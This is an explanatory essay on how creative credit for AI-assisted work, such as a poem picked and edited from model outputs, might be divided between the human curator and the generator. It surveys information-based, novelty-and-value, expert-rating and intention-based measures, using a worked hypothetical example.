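# Measuring How Much Creative Credit Belongs to the Human Curator and How Much to the Generator

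## What is being divided between the person and the model?

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images, music or code on request. A person who makes a poem with one usually asks for it, looks over the results, throws most of them away and perhaps changes a few lines of what remains. People disagree about how much of the finished poem to credit to the person and how much to the model. Computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have all proposed ways to divide the credit, and their proposals often measure different things. The *generator* is the model that produces the candidate works, and the *curator* is the person who prompts it and selects, arranges, rejects or edits what it produces.

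A curator can do any of the following:

- set the aim, which includes deciding that there should be a poem at all
- write the prompt, the instruction the model works from
- supply material of her own, such as notes, a draft or a photograph
- select one output from several
- arrange outputs in an order, or combine parts of them
- reject, which may mean turning down a whole batch and asking for something different
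- edit the result by hand
- decide to publish it

Cao (2026) argues in *What Makes Creation Human?* that whether a work is the person's own cannot be settled by the number of manual steps, the degree of automation, who had the first idea or who made the final pick. Someone can type dozens of prompts and still only move among the options the system offers, while someone else can leave nearly all the execution to the model but decide the theme, the structure and the standard a draft must meet. Rejection also matters on this view, because turning a draft down for a reason, and getting a different kind of draft as a result, is one way a person's judgement enters the work.

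The blogger Masley, who makes AI images and songs for pleasure, compares making an AI image to finding a neat rock. The finder isn't responsible for the rock's shape but perhaps deserves some credit for knowing where to look. Masley thinks curation is as valuable as creation, but separate from it. One reader replied that the two lie on a spectrum. Some image software lets users set where each element goes or rework one region at a time, so they partly shape the image themselves.

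A language model writes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different pick early on changes the probabilities for everything after it, so one prompt can lead to many different poems. A setting called "temperature" controls the randomness, and at zero the procedure always picks the most likely token. Even then, a commercial service may return different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mostly to server load, because the number of requests a server handles together changes the rounding in its arithmetic.

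Different poems can still be very alike. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, had 16 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) write a total of 1.1 million poems. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Asked for a haiku about incarceration, one model opened with "Cold stone walls confine" and a model from another family with "Cold steel walls confine". Each model also had many words and rhymes that it seldom used. So a curator who asks for a few dozen poems will probably get many similar ones and a few unusual ones, and finding the unusual ones takes some reading.

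The probabilities come from training on other people's work, which makes the writers and artists behind the training data a third claimant. Their credit is hard to assign to individuals. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) reports experiments by Zheng Dai and David Gifford on image generators, in which the larger the training set was, the less any one training example affected a given output. With enough data, they could often remove every picture by a given artist without changing the generated image. Whether this holds for language models is an open question, and even where it holds, it applies only to artists one at a time, since removing all of them would leave no model. Measures of the curator's share leave this third claim aside and divide the work between the trained model and the person using it.

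### Contribution, credit, authorship, ownership, responsibility

Arguments over whose poem it is tend to run five things together.

*Causal contribution* is the difference a party made to the work, whether or not it deserves credit for it. *Creative credit* is the recognition a party deserves for the work's creative qualities. A curator who clicks "generate" a second time may get a completely different poem, but nobody would praise her for the click. Giving credit is a separate, public act. Creative Commons' issue brief *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) defines attribution as giving appropriate credit to the people and sources behind a work, partly so that readers can decide whether to trust it. Under that definition, someone can name a model as a source without admiring it.

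*Authorship* is a status that communities give to makers on different grounds. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older legal and Romantic picture of the author as the sole originator of a text, which stresses individual labour and originality. Journalism and science also require authors to take responsibility for the content. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, expects every author of a paper to know of its publication and to take equal responsibility for it. Under copyright law, authorship depends on human input.

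*Ownership* is the legal right to control and sell the work, and a contract can pass it to someone who contributed nothing. *Responsibility* means having to answer for the work. Cao ties this closely to authorship, describing an author as someone who can defend the work, respond to challenges, and correct or withdraw it.

Suppose a greeting-card company employs Mara to supply verses. She types "a four-line get-well verse", takes the first one that comes back and sends it to the printer. A customer later complains that the third line reads like a joke about dying. Mara made a real causal contribution, since this verse would not exist without her request, although a colleague typing the same words would have got something similar. She deserves almost no creative credit. Opinions differ on who the author is. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) surveys positions that range from co-authorship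 between user and system to the view that AI outputs are "authorless works". The company owns the cards, along with whatever rights exist in the verse. Mara and the company are fully responsible for the line, because they let it through and the model cannot apologise or recall the cards.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023) describe this last pattern as an asymmetry between credit and blame, in an argument that *The Ethics of Generative AI* calls influential. A person who relies on AI help is open to blame if the work goes wrong but doesn't earn matching praise if it goes well. So even if some measure puts the model's part of a text at 90%, the person may be more than 10% responsible for it.

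Creative credit is usually given for some mix of novelty, value and intention. Novelty is how far a work differs from what its maker, or anyone, had produced before. Value is how good or useful the work is to a stated audience. Intention is the set of aims and reasons that guided the choices made in it. A reader can judge value from the text alone and novelty by comparing the text with earlier work, and neither judgment should depend on who or what produced the words. Intention, however, belongs to the maker. This is roughly why Cao separates the creativity of a work from the creative agency of the person presenting it. The two used to occur together, but a person using a generator can present a creative work without having been creative.

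### Bits, surprisal and the chosen poem

Some of the measures use *surprisal*, which expresses how unexpected an event was. An event with probability *p* has a surprisal of −log₂ *p* *bits*. A fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2, so heads has a surprisal of 1 bit. A fair die shows a four with probability 1/6, so a four has a surprisal of about 2.58 bits. A certain event has a surprisal of 0. When independent events happen together, their probabilities multiply and their surprisals add, so a head and a four together have a surprisal of about 3.58 bits.

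Text works in much the same way, except that the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. A token with probability 1/2 adds one bit to the total, and a token with probability 1/1000 adds about ten. The total is the surprisal of the whole text under that model, and a model with different probabilities would give a different total.

A made-up case, called the chosen poem, makes the measures easier to compare. A curator wants a poem for a town newsletter about the railway station, which has closed. She types a short prompt, and the model returns 64 poems. She picks one with 12 lines and 100 words, and rewrites two of the lines. The poem is still 100 words long, and the rewritten lines contain 16 of them, so the other 84 are unchanged from the model's output. She has set an aim, written a prompt, selected one poem, rejected 63, edited the poem and published it. She supplied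 no material beyond the prompt and arranged nothing.

Assume also that the model gives the picked poem, before she edited it, 400 bits of surprisal without the prompt and 300 bits with it, or 4 bits a word against 3. On average, each word was as hard to guess as one pick among 16 equally likely words without the prompt, and one among 8 with it. These figures follow the method of Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, who score a text with and without the human input and attribute the drop to the person. They call the result an informational contribution and warn against equating it with creativity or originality. They also note that human editing and selection may provide significant creative input, and selecting and editing are most of what this curator did.

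She wrote 16% of the words and a sixth of the lines, but both figures would be the same if she had picked her poem at random.

### Four tests for a measure

A better measure than a word count should pass four tests.

A measure of the person's contribution should respond to what the person did and not to surface style. To test their own measure for this, Xie and colleagues kept the human input for a set of news articles fixed and added one of four instructions: write informally, write formally, tell it as a vivid story, or report it objectively. The scores hardly changed. That is reassuring for news, but I'm more hesitant to call it a success for poetry, because an instruction about tone is also something the person did, and tone may be what she cares about most in a poem. If the curator of the chosen poem rewrote her two lines only to make them plainer, a good measure would have to reflect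 the change.

Skilled choice should also score differently from random choice, and there is evidence that the two give different results. In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, Köbis and Mossink (2020) gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the first two lines of poems by professional poets and had it continue them. In one version of the experiment, the two researchers agreed on which of the model's poems were best and used those. In the other, they picked at random from the same outputs. Judges then saw ten pairs, each with one human and one machine poem, and earned money for correctly identifying which was which. They averaged 6.55 correct answers out of ten when the machine poems were picked at random and 5.37 when the researchers chose them, compared with 5 for guessing. GPT-2 was erratic by current standards, so the gap may well be smaller for a model whose worst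 poem is competent. A measure that records only that someone selected a poem from a set would give skilled and random choice the same score.

The measurement can also change with the model. Matthews and Hamilton found the word "plea" in 26% to 53% of the poems by Google's Gemma 3 models and in no more than 2% of those by any other model, so a poem containing it is likely to surprise some models less than others. The chosen poem's 400 bits might be 430 under another model, even though the curator did nothing different. Xie and colleagues used two open models to score news articles from six different generators, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Articles that a model had polished from a full text still scored above those it had written from a summary, which scored above those written from a title. A consistent order is enough to rank people's contributions, but splitting a fee requires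 the number itself to stay stable.

People will try to raise the score once money or a grade depends on it. Xie and colleagues tested their measure against two such attacks and it held up, but they expect cleverer ones. For example, the curator could paste the chosen poem into a new conversation, present it as her own draft and ask for a light polish. That input makes the returned poem almost completely predictable, so its surprisal with the prompt drops from 300 bits to nearly zero, and the formula credits her with almost the whole poem. The method assumes that the author can document the original human input, and the score is only as reliable as that documentation.

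## How are novelty and value scored?

Researchers in computational creativity, the field that builds programs to write, paint and compose, were scoring machine-made work long before today's generative models existed. They usually rate how new and how good the finished work is. They designed most of these measures for programs that run by themselves, so the measures have no obvious place for a human curator.

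### New to whom?

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished two kinds of novelty. An idea is P-creative (P for personal) if it is new to whoever had it, and H-creative (H for historical) if nobody had it before. A child who works out alone that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has had a P-creative idea, even though other people had it centuries earlier. Boden thought P-creativity was the kind to study to understand how creating works, because it concerns how far an agent gets beyond what it already knew.

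H-novelty is easy to achieve in a text of any real length. Given the prompt, the chosen poem had a surprisal of 300 bits under the model, so the model had a 1 in 2³⁰⁰ chance of producing that exact text on any one try. It's safe to assume that nobody had written it before. The same is probably true of most of the 63 poems the curator rejected, and of a hundred words drawn at random from a dictionary. Boden called this trivial kind "mere novelty".

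P-novelty is harder to apply because the poem has two possible makers. The poem was new to the curator when she first read it, but any poem is new to a first-time reader. Her P-novelty therefore has to be judged on the 16 words she produced. The model's output would be compared with its training data, which people outside the company usually can't inspect.

### Ritchie's criteria

Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, turned novelty and value into arithmetic. He wanted to be able to say whether a program had behaved creatively on a particular occasion, using only what an observer can see. The method needs four things:

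- the *result set* R, which is everything the program produced
- a *typicality* rating from 0 to 1 for each item, saying how far it counts as an example of its kind
- a *value* rating from 0 to 1, saying how good it is
- the *inspiring set* I, the known examples that guided the making of the program

People normally rate both typicality and value. Typicality is included because the poetry programs of the time often produced texts that readers wouldn't have called poems, so producing a recognisable poem was already an achievement. Nobody rates novelty directly. An item can be new because it is untypical of its genre or because it isn't in the inspiring set.

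Suppose a panel of newsletter readers rates ten of the 64 station poems, and a librarian checks each of the ten against published verse. Published verse has to stand in for the inspiring set because nobody could list everything in a language model's training data.

| Poem | Typicality | Value | Already published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | no |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | no |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | no |
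| 4, an old railway poem copied word for word | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | no |
| 6, the chosen poem before editing | 0.8 | 0.8 | no |
| 7, set out like a departure board | 0.3 | 0.7 | no |
| 8, a list of facts about trains | 0.2 | 0.2 | no |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | no |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | no |

Call a poem good if its value is at least 0.7, and untypical if its typicality is at most 0.3. Let G be the good poems (4, 6 and 7) and U the untypical ones (7 and 8), and let vertical bars count the items in a set. Four of Ritchie's 18 criteria, in simplified notation, then give:

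- Criterion 4, the share of outputs that are good: |G| / |R| = 3/10 = 0.3
- Criterion 7, the share of untypical outputs that are good: |G ∩ U| / |U| = 1/2 = 0.5
- Criterion 10a, the share of outputs that aren't copies: 1 − |R ∩ I| / |R| = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9
- Criterion 14, the share of outputs that are both good and new: |G − I| / |R| = 2/10 = 0.2

Ritchie originally wrote each criterion as a test, which a program passed if its score exceeded some threshold. Researchers who adopted the criteria mostly just reported the scores, and Ritchie came to think that these might be a more useful description of a program's behaviour than a list of passes and fails.

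The newsletter's readers see only poem 6. If R contains just that poem, criterion 14 rises from 0.2 to 1/1 = 1.0, although the model did nothing different. The whole increase comes from the curator's choice, but the formula would credit it to the program. This gap is the starting point for the curation coefficient, the share of a generator's outputs that a curator considers fit to show. The 1.0 also doesn't prove that she chose well, because a random pick from these ten poems would score the same one time in five.

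Ritchie knew about this problem. He considered a user who watches what a program has done so far and steers it, and judged the case "beyond the current framework". The framework deliberately ignores how a program works, and handling such a user would mean modelling the program's intermediate steps. An earlier version, *Assessing Creativity* (Ritchie, 2001), mentions whether a person worked unaided as one of the minor things people consider when they judge creativity, but that factor is close to being the main one for dividing credit.

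### Thresholds, labour and a ridiculous artist

The scores depend heavily on the thresholds the evaluator chooses. Lowering the value threshold for the ten poems from 0.8 to 0.5 raises criterion 14 from 0.1 to 0.5. The same thing happened with real data when Pablo Gervás applied the criteria to WASP, his program for writing four-line stanzas in the metre of a 16th-century Spanish sonnet. He ran it 12 times from each of 14 starting points and had volunteers rate the 168 results. With every threshold at 0.7, 24% of the stanzas counted as good, compared with 50% at 0.5 and 68% at 0.3. Ritchie suggested setting the thresholds from ratings of human work, which at least gives a reason for choosing one number over another.

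The rating is also a lot of work. Five readers rating all 64 station poems for typicality and value would make 640 judgments to assess one afternoon's output. Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2018), in *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, a survey for people who build creative programs, report that the criteria have fallen out of favour and cite an earlier evaluator's complaint that the criteria are cumbersome to apply.

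Another weakness, which matters more for a curator, is that an output counts as a copy only if it exactly matches a member of the inspiring set. If the curator had picked poem 4 and changed one word, the criteria would have treated an old railway poem as new. Ritchie acknowledged this and proposed counting anything within a certain distance of the inspiring set as a copy, though somebody would still have to decide how to measure the distance.

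Ritchie had meant his criteria as a repertoire to select from, with reasons given for each choice. He complained that others applied all 14 original criteria as if they had equal status, including two that only check whether a program produces the right kind of thing at all. He also objected that some changed the meaning of the ratings while keeping the formulas. For example, the evaluation of Divago, a program that blends concepts, defined typicality as closeness to the inspiring set, which made two separate kinds of novelty nearly the same.

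In *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, Ventura tried to break the criteria with an imaginary program called RASTER. It fills a 450 × 350 grid with random black and white pixels, then picks a random picture from the web and reduces it to black and white. If the two images are nearly identical, RASTER outputs its own, and otherwise it starts again. RASTER has no inspiring set, and Ventura uses one rating, how recognisable the image is, for both typicality and value. Under those conditions only three of the 18 criteria give separate information, and RASTER passes all three as the required match gets closer. A faster version, which breeds new images from a stock of examples, passes six out of seven.

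Ventura thought RASTER was definitely not creative, so he concluded that the 18 criteria were not enough. He suggested a 19th, the number of finished works divided by the total of finished and discarded works, which would penalise a program that meets the others by discarding nearly everything it makes. The station poems score 1/64, or about 0.016. That may be a fair mark against the model, but the 63 rejections are also most of the evidence that the curator contributed anything, and the criterion counts them the same way whether a person or a program made them.

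Jordanous (2018), in *Creativity vs quality*, objects that the thought experiment tests only quality, because it rates only recognisability. She had found the same confusion in a survey of 75 programs that their makers presented as creative. The makers of only 26 discussed how creative their program was, while the makers of 32 assessed its quality or accuracy instead. Other frameworks, such as the creative tripod and the FACE model, go beyond the product to assess the traits a system appears to have or the kinds of thing it generates.

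### What did the input add?

One early measure, proposed in *The Effect of Input Knowledge on Creativity* (Colton, Pease and Ritchie, 2001), looks at what people put into a program and how far the designer rigged the result. It came out of a dispute about AM, a program by Douglas Lenat that seemed to move from set theory into number theory and rediscover numbers. Critics pointed out that AM had done so using a hand-made piece of knowledge that caused it to treat certain collections as numbers.

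Call everything the program starts with K. Run the program and keep the high-value outputs. Then remove one piece of knowledge, K′, and run it again. The good outputs that have disappeared are the *dependency set* D of that piece. Some of them will be reinventions, which were already in the inspiring set, and the rest will be new. The fine-tuning score of K′ is

ft(K′) = (number of reinventions in D) / (number of new works in D).

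A score above 1 means the piece served mainly to reproduce known things. If D contains reinventions and nothing new, the piece is fine-tuned outright. K can include procedures for making, adapting and judging works, as well as settings and data. The formula doesn't distinguish between these kinds of input or record who supplied them.

A prompt is also input knowledge, so the same measure can be applied to the curator's contribution. Suppose her prompt included the phrase "the waiting-room clock that nobody stopped". With the full prompt, readers find nine good poems among the 64, one a copy and eight new. Without the phrase, another 64 poems include four good ones, all new. The phrase accounts for one copy and four new poems, so its fine-tuning score is 1/4. The share of new good poems that depend on her phrase, 4/8 or a half, is closer to what the curator would want.

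This gives some evidence of who contributed what, and it can count against her. If the poems improve when the phrase is removed, Colton and colleagues would class the phrase as creatively destructive. But a language model won't write the same poems twice, so the comparison has to be between counts, and with counts this small a difference of four could easily be luck. The measure also ignores everything she did after the model produced the poems. Finally, the shares don't add up to one. Removing the phrase loses half the new good poems and removing the model loses all of them, which comes to 150% because many of the poems needed both.

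A simpler approach is to subtract the input. Ritchie's *A closer look at creativity as search* defines a system's discoveries as everything it reaches except what it had at the start. If the curator pasted in her own stanza and the model returned it unchanged, the stanza wouldn't be the model's discovery. A curator could game this measure in the same way as the information measure of Xie and colleagues, by passing off the model's text as her own.

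John Koza and colleagues had a similar idea in genetic programming, which evolves programs by a process like natural selection. They considered the ratio of the value a method adds to the value its human designers put in. The chess computer Deep Blue was a great success, but its ratio was disappointingly low. Ritchie liked the idea but asked how anyone would calculate the ratio.

### Asking experts

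In the early 1980s, the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced a different method, the *consensual assessment technique*. People with similar experience each make something, such as a collage, and experts in that field rate how creative each piece is. The experts work alone, must use the whole scale, and are given no definition of creativity or criteria for judging it. If their ratings agree well enough, the average becomes the score. Lamb and colleagues point out that juries, critics and editors judge work in much the same way, except that they talk to each other.

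Researchers often measure the agreement with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when judges rank and space the works alike. Suppose three poets rate four poems from 1 to 7. The first poet gives them 6, 4, 2 and 5, the second 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the third 6, 3, 2 and 5. The variances of the three sets of ratings, a measure of their spread, are 2.19, 1.25 and 2.50, which add up to 5.94. The poems' total scores are 17, 11, 7 and 12, with a variance of 12.69. When judges agree, the totals are further apart, so their variance is larger compared with the sum of the judges' variances. For three judges, alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 5.94/12.69), or about 0.80, and researchers commonly accept anything above 0.7. Most of the disagreement here is over the last poem, which the second poet rated 2 and the others rated 5.

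Lamb and colleagues report that judges agree well in practice if they are expert enough. People without that expertise can lose track of what they are rating. One of Jordanous's respondents, asked to score how creative a system was, admitted to going by how much they liked the result.

High agreement among judges still doesn't show how to divide credit. Three poets could agree perfectly that the station poem deserves a 6 without knowing that a model drafted it. The method also assumes that the makers had comparable experience and worked under the same conditions, so it can rank 20 curators who used the same generator on the same task. That ranking would be informative, because differences between the scores would come from the curators and from luck. But the method can't compare a curator with the generator, or with a poet who had no generator.

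Some researchers want to replace the experts with programs. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025) applies consensual assessment with language models as the judges, and *CLIN* (2026) builds automatic scores for short Persian literary texts and compares them with human ratings. The most common automatic score for novelty uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The further a story's list is from those of other stories, the higher its novelty score. A workshop overview, *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2026), still names creativity metrics validated against human creativity as an important research direction.

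### When novelty and value pull apart

The parts of a creativity score often don't go together, though combining them into a single score assumes that they do. Lamb and colleagues cite three studies in which people's ratings of novelty or surprise tended to fall as their ratings of most other qualities the researchers wanted rose. In one, readers found random statements more surprising than anything written by people or by the program, but rated them worse on everything else. In another study, of tasks where people list as many ideas as they can, judges' ratings of creativity rose with novelty and had no clear link with usefulness.

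The weighting can therefore decide whether a curator's edit counts as an improvement. Suppose she rewrites her two lines to make them plainer, and readers raise the poem's value by 0.1 and lower its novelty by 0.1. If the score is a simple average of the two, her edit doesn't change it. If value has twice the weight of novelty, her edit raises the score, and if novelty has more weight, her edit lowers it. She made the lines plainer on purpose because she was writing for a newsletter, but none of these scores takes that into account.

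### People, models and both together

Recent studies mostly compare groups. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines 28 studies with 8,214 participants and reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two group averages measured in standard deviations. Models working alone scored about the same as people working alone (*g* = −0.05). People with AI help scored higher than people without it (*g* = 0.27), which, if scores follow a bell curve, puts the average assisted person ahead of about 61% of unassisted people. Assisted people's ideas were also much less varied (*g* = −0.86). The 0.27 measures the average effect of AI help across a group, not how much of any one assisted story came from the person.

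Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, collected 1,212 ideas for improving a staff cafeteria, dealing with disruptive office parties and saving water. Trained judges rated the ideas for creativity, novelty and usefulness. Some ideas came from 102 pairs of people chatting online, some from a single GPT-4 and some from two copies of GPT-4. In one arrangement, one copy proposed an idea and the other scored it out of ten and sent back comments until it gave a ten, which took about four exchanges. In all three tasks, the AI pairs beat the human pairs on creativity and novelty, and beat the single model on novelty. Results for usefulness were more mixed, and the AI pairs did no better than people on the party problem.

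In this study, a second copy of the model read each draft, said what was wrong with it and asked for another, and novelty rose. That is much of what a curator does, although no condition paired a person with a model. If a person had given the comments, the judges would have seen the same sort of improvement and could not have told whether it came from a person or a model.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, come closest to separating the contributions. They split the writing of a short story into planning, drafting, and two rounds of reviewing and revising, with a different contributor at each stage. Some chains were all people, some were all copies of GPT-4 Turbo, and in others people took a single role and the model did the rest. The study involved 333 people and produced 427 stories. Four readers, who didn't know where a story had come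 from, rated each one for creativity on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured diversity by using embeddings to calculate how far each story was from others on the same prompt.

| | All human | All AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average creativity rating (1 to 7) | 4.35 | 5.10 |
| Average diversity (higher means less alike) | 0.53 | 0.19 |

The mixed chains fell between these. When a person wrote the plan and the model did the rest, the stories were rated as creative as those from the all-AI chains and were more diverse, and the extra diversity lasted through all the later AI stages. When people did the revising, diversity rose but creativity fell. Having people draft or review made much less difference. In the all-human chains, contributors often dropped or transformed parts of the plot, while the AI contributors mostly paraphrased and elaborated. One person received a draft about a young man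 asleep on a bench, which had drifted from the prompt, and rewrote it as a story about an AI becoming conscious. The story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75.

These results suggest that the person who sets the direction makes a lasting contribution, which is encouraging for a curator whose main input is an idea. But the raters weren't experts, and both this study and Luan's used GPT-4 models that are far behind current ones. The ranking can also reverse depending on who writes and who judges. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes 48 stories by professional writers and older language models, judged by creative writing teachers, literary agents and trained writers. The human stories passed 84.7% of the judges' creativity tests, compared with 27.9% for GPT-4 and 30.0% for an early Claude.

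Even Li and colleagues learn about roles by comparing groups of stories that differ in one respect. Nobody could tell from a single story's creativity score of 5.1 which stage a person had done.

### One poem, four histories

The reason is simple enough to state exactly. A rating of the finished work depends only on the text and on who is judging it. Imagine four ways in which the same station poem, word for word, could have come about:

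- The curator wrote every word herself.
- She typed a short prompt and took the first poem that came back.
- She read 64 poems, picked one and rewrote two lines.
- A program sent the prompt and posted the result, and nobody read it before it went out.

The same panel doesn't know where the poem came from and gives it the same novelty and value scores in all four cases. Her share of the credit should be everything in the first case, very little in the second, something in between in the third and nothing in the fourth. A rule based only on the score must give her the same share in all four, so it must be wrong in at least three. More expert judges or better-chosen thresholds would make the score more accurate, but it still couldn't distinguish the four histories.

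Readers can estimate how much the editing added by scoring both the draft and the finished poem. If they gave the model's draft 0.8 for value and the edited poem 0.9, the rewritten lines added 0.1. This requires someone to have kept the draft, which isn't in the newsletter. The 0.1 also doesn't credit her for picking that draft out of the 64. To score that choice, the panel would need to see the other 63.

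## Can intention be measured?

All four histories of the station poem produce the same text, but they differ in what anyone meant by it. In one the curator meant every word, while in another nobody meant anything because nobody read the poem before it went out. Some researchers think credit should depend on that difference, so they look for evidence of what a maker was trying to do and why.

Colton (2008), in *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, tells a story about an art lover who meets two painters at an exhibition. Both of their paintings look like random dots. The first painter explains that each dot is a friend, with its colour showing how the painter feels about them and its position showing how close they are. The second says the dots really are random. A week later the art lover comes back to buy the first painting, can't tell which one it is,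 and buys neither. Colton finds this reasonable, because people who care about art often care about the ideas, effort and skill behind it. Jordanous, in *Four PPPPerspectives on Computational Creativity*, asks whether the story is about creativity at all, or only about which painting is more appealing. The objection is fair, but a newsletter reader who wants to know what the curator did has the same problem as the art lover, because the page doesn't show the curator's reasons.

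### The creative tripod

Colton would call software creative only if it showed skill, appreciation and imagination, which he pictured as the legs of a tripod. A painter without skill would never produce anything, one without appreciation would never produce anything of value, and one without imagination would produce pastiches at best. AARON, a painting program that the artist Harold Cohen developed over decades, fails on appreciation because, although it invented scenes and painted them, Cohen decided each morning which pictures to keep. He and AARON split the work much as the curator and the language model do.

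Colton also divided each leg into sections for the programmer, the computer and the person looking at the work, with longer sections for parties that contributed more. This is close to a method for dividing credit, but he gave no scale. Suppose, then, that a newsletter reader hears how the station poem was made and divides ten points among the three parties on each leg, with the curator in the programmer's place.

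| | Curator | Generator | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Appreciation | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Imagination | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 15 | 2 |

The generator leads by 15 to 13 on total scores. But a tripod falls over if one leg is missing, so perhaps each party should be judged by its lowest score, in which case the curator leads by 2 to 1. Colton's proposal does not specify which method to use.

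A bigger problem is that the points record what the reader believes about the process. Colton intended this. *Stakeholder Groups in Computational Creativity Research and Practice*, a later chapter by Colton, Pease and colleagues, compares creativity to colour, a quality that depends on who is perceiving it. Colton presented his own program, The Painting Fool, as an artist. He wrote its website in the program's voice and posted videos of it adding one stroke at a time. He reports that people valued the pictures more after watching, though he admits the evidence is anecdotal. So whoever describes how the station poem was made can change the points even though the process stays the same.

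*Assessing Progress in Building Autonomously Creative Systems* (Colton, Pease and colleagues, 2014) later extended the list to nine qualities, including intentionality, accountability and reflection. It also recommended asking people whether software seems *uncreative*, since they agree about that more readily. Their answers might establish whether a program deserves any credit, but they help little in deciding how much.

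### Who performed which act?

The FACE model, from Colton, Charnley and Pease, in *Computational Creativity Theory*, replaces impressions with a list of acts. The letters stand for four things a maker can produce:

- *framing*, a piece of text that explains or justifies the work
- an *aesthetic measure*, a function that gives candidate works a score
- a *concept*, meaning a program, or something that works like one, that takes an input and produces an output
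- an *expression* of the concept, which is one example of what it produces

A party can produce any of these directly or invent a new method for producing them, which makes eight kinds of act. In the notation, a bar over an act means that a person performed it rather than the software. For the chosen poem, the nearest thing to a concept is the curator's brief.

| Act | In the station poem | Who did it |
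|---|---|---|
| Framing | none, as the newsletter printed no note with the poem | nobody |
| Aesthetic measure | the standard she judged the 64 poems by | curator |
| Concept | the brief for a poem about the closed station | curator |
| Example | 64 poems, and then two new lines | generator, then curator |
| New methods for any of these | none that afternoon | nobody |

This table gives a different answer for each of the four histories, whereas a rating of the finished text does not. If she wrote every word, the concept, the standard and the example are all hers. If she took the first poem that came back, only the concept is hers. If she read 64 poems, the concept, the standard and part of the example are hers. If a program posted the poem unread, none of the three is hers. A curator who picked at random would also lose the standard.

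Colton, Charnley and Pease suggest that people might agree to rank the acts, for example by counting inventing an aesthetic measure as more creative than inventing a concept, and inventing a concept as more creative than producing an example. On that ranking the curator ranks well above the model, although the model wrote 84 of the 100 words. But they designed FACE for software and made no claims about its use for people. The table also records only whether an act happened, so "I like rhymes" counts as one aesthetic measure, and so does a poetry editor's judgment developed over twenty years.

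Where the concept lies is also debatable. Ventura (2026), in *A Process-centric Analysis of Modern Generative AI As Computational Creativity*, applies FACE to current generative models and locates the concept in the training data, which the developers chose. On this reading, the curator's brief only steers the model within a space the developers had already defined. Ventura finds an aesthetic measure only in the loose sense that training makes some outputs more probable than others, and no framing or invention of new concepts or measures. Ventura deliberately leaves people working with a model out of the analysis because that case probably needs different tools.

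By 2014 Colton and Pease had themselves decided that FACE could not adequately describe how creative acts pass back and forth between programmer and program. They and their colleagues turned to diagrams that follow a system over time, and one of their examples is nearly the station poem. A program writes some poems, and a user thinks of a standard, such as plenty of rhyme, and uses it to choose one to print. The researchers class thinking of the standard as a creative act but choosing the poem as an "administrative" one, because it introduces nothing new. In the next version the programmer turns the rhyme standard into code and the software chooses the poem.

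If that is right, a curator who picks by a rule she could write down deserves credit for the rule and very little for the picking. This seems fair when the rule is to count rhymes. It's less convincing when the curator doesn't know what she wants until she sees it, because she then expresses her standard only through her picks.

### Framing

In 1973 the artist Michael Craig-Martin put a glass of water on a shelf beside a text explaining that he had changed it into an oak tree. The National Gallery of Australia bought the work. In *On the Notion of Framing in Computational Creativity*, Charnley, Pease and Colton argue that the glass has no creative value without the text, which is an example of framing, and that creative software should therefore frame its own work. Drawing on the broadcaster John Tusa's interviews with 13 artists, they reduce framing to why the maker did something, what they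 meant by it and how they did it. *Framing In Computational Creativity* (Cook, Colton and colleagues, 2019) surveys the systems that attempt this.

Unlike an artist, who forgets how a picture came about, a program can store every decision, so an evolutionary art system could list the ancestors of a finished image. But Charnley and colleagues also say that framing needn't be accurate, since artists are often vague or untruthful about their work, and they propose pairing the art program with a story generator that makes up some of the account. Audiences may well enjoy this more, but it is useless for measuring intention, because a good invented story would score as well as a true one.

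Some people hold that any program that produces output displays intent. In *The Creative Act as AI Research*, McCormack and McNamara disagree. They think the large models behind current generators have no intention and cannot be curious about anything. The two sides probably mean different things by the word. A program can have a goal in the sense that somebody set it up to reach one, but still lack purposes of its own.

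### Standards of one's own

Jennings (2008), in *Developing Creativity*, tries to pin down what having purposes of its own would require of a system, and calls it *creative autonomy*. There are three conditions:

- the system can judge a work without consulting anybody
- it changes its own standards without anybody directing when or how
- neither the judgments nor the changes are purely random

The model behind the station poem can meet the first condition, because it will rate its 64 poems out of ten if the curator asks, and Jennings allows a system to start from standards it learned elsewhere. The second is harder to meet, because the model's ratings change when she asks for something different during her session, and otherwise only when the company retrains it.

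Jennings thought that a system learning from a single critic would become a "fun-house mirror reflection" of that person. Jennings instead proposed a system that would learn the tastes of many critics, like some of them more than others, and be motivated to rate its own past successes highly. If a favourite critic turned against a work the system was "proud" of, the system would have to form its own standard to keep rating that work highly. Jennings only sketched this design and left the demonstration to later work.

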